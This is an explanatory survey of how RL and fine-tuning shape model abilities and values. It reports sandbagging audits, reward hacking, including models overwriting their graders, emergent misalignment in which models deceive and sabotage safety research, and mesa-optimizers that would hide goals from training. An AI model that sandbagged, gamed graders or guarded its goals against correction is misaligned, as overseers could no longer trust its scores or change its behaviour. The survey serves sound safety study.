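A later experiment made the hidden abilities harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or scoring below their ability on certain tests. Another team had to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the networks' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

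Training on one correct demonstration from the test in question nevertheless restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Demonstrations from tests on which the models had not been underperforming did not restore performance, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result for areas that had never been locked.

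An ability that a model doesn't use may be harder to bring out than one locked behind a password. Password training teaches the model to perform the task very well in one situation, so the strong behaviour stays available and a simple switch controls it. An ordinary unused ability may depend on context in more complex ways, or may consist of separate skills that the model has never combined. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained from scratch with the lock in place needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that reasons about its own underperformance might resist elicitation. Restoring an ability with one demonstration is therefore probably close to the easiest case.

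### Why a test score is a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on a system's capability, provided that the successes did not come from guessing or leaked answers. A system that scores 60% under one set of conditions can score at least 60% under the best conditions, and failed tests, however many, cannot rule out better conditions. A tester who tries hundreds of prompts and reports the best one also has to check it on new problems, because its high score may be due to luck. Upper bounds need a different kind of argument, such as a calculation of how many facts the parameters can store.

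A score that stays flat during training may therefore show only that the method of testing has reached its limit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two copies saved during the training of OLMo models both scored 3.5% on artificial arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Copies with the same test score thus differed greatly in how much they could gain from further training. But the second copy couldn't necessarily solve 55% of the problems before RL, since RL might have taught it part of what was missing.

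### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

A tester who fine-tunes a model to reveal an ability can accidentally teach it that ability instead. With enough examples, a model that knows no Greek learns some, and its final score doesn't measure what it knew before. The difference between revealing and teaching matters for safety because an ability that a single example can bring out is easier to misuse than one that needs expensive training.

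One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much the model learns from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each example when first seen − final loss on new examples).

Suppose two models start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, equivalent to guessing a coin toss, and both end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.1 after one example, so its excess loss, meaning the loss above that final level, totals 0.9 bits over training. The second improves steadily, so its excess loss averages about 0.45 bits per example and totals about 450. The two models start with the same score and end with the same score, but the first probably needed only a hint, while the second had to learn the task.

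*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. The measure needs care, because a model may also improve quickly at first by learning the expected answer format. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model fine-tuned on the identifiers of medical terms learned a term's identifier sooner if it had already partly encoded the link between the two. Because knowledge can be partial in this way, any fixed boundary between eliciting and teaching is somewhat arbitrary.

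Another approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could achieve 95%. Such a small number of parameters can hold little new knowledge, so most of the ability that training them brings out was probably already in the model.

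Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the same idea to look for dispositions. They trained models to behave badly, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish these models from controls. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating 5% of the parameters. The models with the hidden disposition adopted the behaviour more strongly than the controls. When the training updated far fewer parameters, neither group learned much. When it updated too many, the controls learned the behaviour too and the difference disappeared.

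The method also worked on a disposition that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Kane and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Updating 5% of the added parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as updating all of them. Under the same limit, the model did not learn to lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had failed to find. Those two may simply be harder to learn, however, because they are further from the model's ordinary answers.

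Mao and colleagues instead gave each attempt a random reward, which carries no information about which answers are correct. Some updates still strengthen useful habits by chance. In one experiment, each training prompt contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training could not have taught the model to solve these problems, because it included no problems and no information about answers.

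But choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, and typical gains were much smaller. In another experiment with random rewards, Mao and colleagues took two copies of OLMo, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, and trained them on identical attempts. When the later copy generated the attempts, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9.

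## How the objective and its grader limit growth

RL compares a model's attempts by their scores, so it can favour one attempt over another only if their scores differ. If two programs pass the same tests, they get the same reward, even if one is fast and easy to read and the other barely works, so longer training will not favour the better one. Progress can therefore stop because of the grader, which may be an automatic check, another neural network or a person, while the model could still improve.

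### A score that tops out

A pass-or-fail score has a maximum. Once a model solves every training problem on every attempt, all the attempts in each group get the same reward, so the rewards no longer change the parameters. This can happen while the model is still far from the best possible performance in mathematics.

Rewards can saturate very early in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program checked exactly whether the model had followed a set of rules. Rewards based only on the final outcome saturated within a few steps, which left the model almost nothing more to learn from. A trainer can respond with harder problems or a finer-grained score, such as one that gives marks for each step or for a program's running time.

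### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Qualities such as helpfulness cannot be checked exactly, so trainers often use a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer and then scores any answer. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the trainer wants but may not match it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a trainer can optimise against such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

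They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and RL changes the model's parameters. To measure how far each method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

RL: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

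The constant a sets how much true reward the optimisation gains at first, and b sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound.

With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results. The last column assumes that the proxy reward equals d, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d.

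| Answers sampled | d | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The answer chosen by proxy score from 22,000 candidates is no better than one chosen that way from six, and the answer chosen from 24 million is no better than a random one. A trainer who watched only the proxy score would still see steady progress as the number of candidates grew.

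Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Under the RL formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. RL moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for a similar gain, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

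Random errors that follow a bell curve don't explain why the true reward fell in the experiments. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Answers with a proxy reward 2 points above the mean then have, on average, a true reward 1 point above the mean, because noise accounts for the other point. Such noise halves the gain but never reverses it. So either the noise had a different shape or the optimisation found kinds of answers that the reward model consistently overrated.

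Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the optimisation earlier.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true reward, the RL formula also fitted the results of these methods, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models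 in best-of-n selection with up to 405 samples. The standard model gave its selected answers the highest proxy rewards of the three, but those answers got the lowest gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

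where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a large sample is only a few standard deviations above average, and this figure rises very slowly with the size of the sample. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Reaching 7.5, twice the first figure, would take about a trillion.

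In their experiments, reward models with up to four billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak in true reward closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model about as well. These experiments chose among existing answers or reweighted them, so they didn't test RL directly. In this account, better data always raises the peak, but each further gain requires many times more data than the last.

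### When automatic checks make mistakes

The programs that grade mathematics and code also make errors, although they look safer because they compare the answer with a key or run the code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these errors with two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a program accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

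*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies. On MATH500, Cai and colleagues found that a checker based on fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests also let errors through. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of those sampled.

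Random grading errors mostly slow learning. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, wrong answers score 0.1 on average and right ones 0.8. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the average update is 30% weaker but still favours right answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH500, compared with 76% without errors. But tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

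A grader error that the model can learn to trigger is far more damaging, because RL reinforces whatever triggers it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it. A model that is right 85% of the time loses reward by switching to a trick that is rewarded 50% of the time, but gains reward if the trick always works.

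Models also learn such tricks when no one plants them. Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a language model as judge, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model could overwrite the program that graded it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts, while its accuracy fell to 1.2%. Khalifa and colleagues gave models a similar opportunity, but the models learned to use it in only two of eight runs with RL alone.

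Most studies cannot score every training attempt exactly, so they use separate tests to infer the damage a flawed grader does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* scored every attempt exactly and found that an overly lenient check lowered the true reward in every repeated run. The drop was statistically significant in most of them.

A grader that is accurate at the start can also become unreliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The stronger model's mistakes were presumably more convincing. An error rate measured before training may therefore be much lower than the grader's error rate later in training.

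### Why self-play passed human level in board games

A fixed grader can stop being useful as the learner improves, but in self-play the challenge grows with the learner. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without training on any human games. It beat the best programs of its time, which were already stronger than any human player.

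Exact rules made this possible. A program can determine without error who has won a game of Go. AlphaZero therefore could not earn a reward for a position that merely looked good, and any trick that won under the rules was part of the skill of playing.

The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it is a beginner or better than any human, so its average score stays in the middle of the range, where the differences between games provide the strongest learning signal. Against a fixed opponent, the player would eventually win nearly every game, and the score could no longer measure its progress.

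AlphaZero also relies on search. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore many possible continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first suggestion. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but search chooses it 60% of the time. Training moves the network towards 60%, and the next search starts from this better network. The network can keep learning from search in this way as long as search chooses better moves than the network would alone.

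*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that self-play in two-player games such as Go and chess will reach superhuman strength, given enough computation and a large enough network. Most tasks people give language models have no opponent and no referee as reliable as the rules of a game. Researchers have therefore tried to build substitutes, starting with a model that grades its own answers.

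### Models that grade their own answers

A model can teach itself by grading its own answers if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the potential benefit the generation-verification gap. To measure it, they have a model answer many questions and keep the answers it judges to be good. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all its answers.

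Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 64% are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. Training the model on the accepted answers should bring its accuracy close to 64%. If its judgement stayed equally good, a second round would raise accuracy to 83% and a third to 93%.

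Song and colleagues tested Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on school arithmetic. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models did not keep improving for more rounds than the smaller ones. As in many RL runs, accuracy with a few attempts rose while coverage over many attempts fell. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

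The same arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose the model's judgement is reversed on another question, so it accepts 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. One round lowers accuracy on this question from 40% to 20%, and a second lowers it to 9%. After a few rounds, the model answers nearly every question the same way each time it is asked, whether rightly or wrongly, so filtering has little left to select from.

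On factual questions, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen2 models by less than one percentage point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Filtering helped the largest Qwen2 model much more on small Sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve. The model solved only 8.8% of them without filtering, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Smaller models gained nothing on these puzzles, so filtering helps on an easily checked task only if the model can do the checking.

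### Models that set their own tasks

A model can also write new problems for itself, which avoids the limit of a fixed problem set. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model invents small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output from its input or finding an input that gives a certain output. Running the program provides an exact check of each answer. The model gets no reward for inventing a task that it always or never solves. For other tasks, the reward is one minus its success rate, so inventing a task it solves in one attempt out of ten gives a reward of 0.9.

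Absolute Zero used no human-written problems, yet it outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. Larger versions gained more across tests of programming and mathematics: 5.7 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These figures don't show how long the gains would continue.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the exact check. Two copies of one model act as challenger and solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers matched.

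Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.2 to 54.7. With more rounds, performance eventually fell at every model size tested. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round and the four-billion-parameter model after the third. Each round contained only 15 solver updates, so even three rounds were short compared with an ordinary RL run.

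Voting is a likely weak point. Suppose the solver chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among nine attempts is then right 73% of the time. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right just 27% of the time, and training usually reinforces the mistake. The challenger gets more reward for questions that divide the solver, and the vote is least reliable on those questions.

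The choice of questions also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver without removing questions that were too easy or too hard, almost all of its improvement in general reasoning disappeared. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which self-play usually collapsed if either the filtering of training data or the connection between rewards and reality failed.

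In chess, a player can defeat an improving opponent only by playing better. The challenger's reward works differently, even with an exact check, because it peaks at a certain success rate. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently capable challenger can reach that rate with tasks that teach nothing useful. For instance, a challenger that aims for 50% could write questions that amount to guessing a coin toss.

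Other systems vary in how long they improve. *Dr. Zero* (2026), in which a model sets itself questions that require searching for information, found little or no gain after the second round. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that smaller models stopped improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that works with both images and text was still improving when the experiment ended after five rounds.

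Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tested whether a fixed grader causes the plateau. They added a judge, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, and compared a version that stayed fixed with one that trained alongside a four-billion-parameter challenger and solver. Progress stopped after about three rounds with the fixed judge but continued through all ten with the improving one. In the same study, R-Zero peaked after two rounds.

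The judge learned to prefer the solver's answers to the challenger's, since only the solver had been trained to answer. It also learned to prefer answers assembled from the models' solutions to smaller parts of a problem over answers written in one go. It was not trained on its own scores, which would have reinforced its mistakes. Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the preferred answers were better. The assembled answers won only 21% of comparisons in the first round but about 70 to 80% later, so they became reliable training examples for the judge only after the solver had improved.

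When J-Zero's judge was held fixed, the total gain shrank by about 18% on tasks with checkable answers and by 40% on open-ended ones. A better grader therefore matters most where no exact check exists, although language models also score those open-ended tests and may reward some of the same features as the judge. J-Zero also started with outside information, because its judge was an existing reward model. The ten rounds updated the solver only 150 times, which is too few to rule out a later plateau.

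### What better graders and new tasks can change

A stronger grader can raise the level at which a model stops improving under RL. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with a four-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a reward of 0.70, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.87. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the benefit of judging grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers. A fixed grader is therefore likely to become less useful as the model improves.

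When a model has solved all its old tasks, new ones can restart learning if the model sometimes succeeds at them and the grader can recognise those successes. Harder tasks do not fix a grader that accepts wrong answers, and they may make the problem worse by producing mistakes that are harder to detect.

Neither remedy is an efficient way to teach a model facts it has never seen. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, while a birth date in the storage experiments described earlier contained about 16. A model with no idea of the date would need tens of thousands of guesses to find it by RL, even with a perfect grader, but one sentence of training text could state it.

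## Whether trained values keep getting stronger

Developers shape a model's dispositions with the same kind of updates that teach it mathematics, because a grader can reward an honest answer just as it can reward a correct sum. Whether a disposition keeps getting stronger depends on what "stronger" means. Suppose Kevin, the porcelain expert, has learned to warn buyers about forgeries. He could become honest more often, warning 99 buyers in 100 instead of 90. His honesty could spread to unfamiliar situations, such as filling in his tax return. Or it could become harder to remove, so that a corrupt employer would need a year instead of a week to train it out of him.

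Frequency is a probability, so it cannot exceed 100%. Spread and resistance have no obvious maximum, because there are always more unfamiliar situations, and an opponent can always train the model against the value for longer. The three can also vary separately. A model might refuse dangerous requests every time in English but comply in a rare language, or lose the habit after a few examples of complying.

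### Habits or a general goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL shapes a model's habits without generally making it want reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update makes it more likely to respond to rubbish in the same way again. The update doesn't strengthen any calculation about reward, because no such calculation led to the action. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, applies this idea to values in general by treating a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in situations like those that formed it.

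One objection is that training favours models that get a lot of reward, so it should produce models that care about reward. Turner replies that training just as strongly favours whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a model that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. In 2025, he added that he had overlooked an effect of pretraining. A language model may already be able to reason about rewards when RL begins, and RL could strengthen that reasoning. He regards the question as empirical.

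Hubinger and colleagues (2019) consider a different outcome in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A network trained on many varied tasks could store a separate habit for each, but it might do better by searching for plans that serve some internal goal. They call a network that searches this way a mesa-optimizer. Its goal has to produce high scores in training, but may differ from the one the trainer intended. For example, a network that learned to seek red objects in mazes would pursue them competently in places where it had never been trained.

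Both accounts allow the frequency of a rewarded behaviour to level off. Once the robot puts away every piece of rubbish, the rewards stop changing the network. The accounts differ on how further training affects behaviour in other situations. If values are habits tied to context, honesty rewarded only in medical conversations should stay mostly within them, and spreading it should take new kinds of example. If training selects a general goal, that goal could govern behaviour in unfamiliar situations without any further reward. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network that understood its training might behave as required to protect its goal from change. It would then score highly, so continued training would not change the goal, however long it lasted.

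The contrast is not absolute, because a network may treat very different situations as similar, and a habit would then spread widely too. Still, the contrast affects what trainers should aim for. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises another essay in which Turner criticises a common plan for safe AI. The plan is to express what people want as a training objective, then produce an AI that cares only about that objective. Turner argues that each step is needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

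### How often a trained stance appears

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied when models acquire their values by testing copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models saved throughout fine-tuning. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates.

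Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the updates. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly made it more neutral but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. The datasets explain the difference, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. As in the "tea" and "coffee" example, imitation moves a model only as far as the proportions in its data.

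Developers often follow this stage with preference training, which uses pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. PPO uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a reference model. SimPO also omits the reference model and trains toward a fixed margin between the two answers' scores.

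Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two standard datasets changed the models' values very little, but their figures vary by training method. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.20, DPO by only 0.01, and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differ in style, so they contain little information about which values to prefer.

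The researchers therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answer as better, PPO left the smaller Llama model's support for immigration unchanged, while DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When they marked the opposing answer as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the model had started with a low probability of opposing immigration. A weaker KL penalty allowed larger changes with PPO, so its lack of effect was not due to a limit of the network either.

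SimPO's smaller change is harder to explain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the margin, because the updates shrink once the model favors the better answer by enough. But varying the margin over a wide range made little difference, and a larger margin should have allowed a larger change if the margin determined where the change stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter most in at least one family of commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. On tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and reward hacking, these models behaved very much like the released versions, which had also gone through RL. The researchers warn that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

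However, changing the examples does not always change the disposition. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. The number of visible examples therefore does not reliably predict how strongly a trait will appear.

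### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Preference training can make a stance far more frequent than it is among the people who supplied the preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A model that imitates their choices gives A 70% of the time. A reward model of the usual kind, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, instead learns scores r for the two answers such that

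share preferring A = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For a share of 70%, the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. RL with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the model's original odds of choosing A over B by e^(0.85/β), or (7/3)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800, so a model that began with no preference ends up choosing A 99.98% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result for both RL and DPO. The table gives the final probability of A for a model that starts at 50%.

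| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | practically 100% |

As in the earlier examples with a KL penalty, more updates would not raise these values. With no penalty, training converges on giving one answer with certainty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the theorem that the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, so the model would give the majority's preferred answer every time, even if the majority were only 51%.

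A model's near-certainty is therefore weak evidence of how strongly anyone held the original preference. A model that takes one side in 99.98% of its answers may look deeply committed, even though three in ten raters disagreed. The same exaggeration affects choices with no moral content, such as a slight preference for one synonym over another.

A starting model that strongly favors one answer can have the opposite effect and suppress the majority's choice. Suppose the model gives A 99% of the time, but 70% of people prefer B. With β = 1, training raises the odds of B from 1/99 to 7/297, so the trained model gives B only 2.3% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports finding it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the same model would give B 98%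 of the time, well above the 70% who prefer it.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can affect a model's conduct in general. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a common way to measure it. A model answers 56 open-ended questions many times, and GPT-4o rates each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 100. A coherent answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned.

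RL can have a similar effect without any examples of bad behaviour to imitate. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat the graders of programming tasks. The models went on to deceive people and sabotage safety research, although no grader had rewarded either behaviour.

Useful traits can spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an OpenAI experiment that replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with conversations designed to reward 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. A second model had the same amount of RL on ordinary data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the second 0.406. The first also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average score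 across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health. The model still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The change therefore came from rewarding the traits, not merely from exposure to difficult situations.

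These results count against the strictest version of the habit view, in which honesty learned in medical conversations stays there. They do not establish that the models have a general goal. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention another explanation, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and narrow training makes one more likely to appear. A model that has read about dishonest people could then generalise from insecure code to lying without planning towards a goal. This would also explain how a little training can have such wide effects, since the training would bring out behaviour the model could already produce.

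It is less clear whether the spread continues with longer narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow examples equally well with less general misconduct, but found no convincing case. If general misconduct depends on how well the model has learned the narrow examples, it should level off when the loss on those examples does. This is an inference from one type of fine-tuning, and testing it would require training well past that point.

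Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. The starting model therefore affects both how much misconduct there is and where it appears.

The form of the examples also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training data from requests for advice to programming tasks, and vice versa, while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell significantly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that small details of the training data had large effects, and describes the phenomenon as much more brittle than earlier work suggests. This sensitivity fits context-dependent habits better than a single goal that applies everywhere.

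### Measuring a trait inside the network

A trainer could check whether a trait is still growing by measuring the network's internal activity instead of waiting for bad answers. *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a way to do this for traits such as sycophancy. The method averages the network's activity over answers that show the trait, then subtracts the average over answers that do not. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. If the model's average position along this direction rises from, for example, 2 before fine-tuning to 5 afterwards, the increase indicates that the trait has grown. A trainer can track this position throughout a run.

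This number has no fixed maximum, like the score a model converts into a probability, so it could keep rising after the model shows the trait in every answer. A rise from 5 to 10 would not mean the model had become twice as sycophantic.

The number may also reflect something other than the trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools could identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning from the strong biases it left in a network's activity. Part of a shift that looks like growing dishonesty might therefore only reflect that the training text was about medicine or code.

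A direction that tracks misalignment in one model may not track it in another. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad examples developed very similar directions for misalignment, which suggested that a single measure could work for all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this by removing such directions from a model's internal activity. The model behaved better when its own direction was removed, but worse when the direction removed came from a model with the same base that had been trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the internal changes rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming better or worse aligned. For now, trainers need to check such measurements against the model's behavior.

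### How firmly a disposition holds

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that more training on a behaviour made it easier to undo. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more desirable training began the second stage with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse than those of the other models.

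The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to the behaviour the model learned in pretraining, and call the effect rebound. It was stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama trained on more text, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

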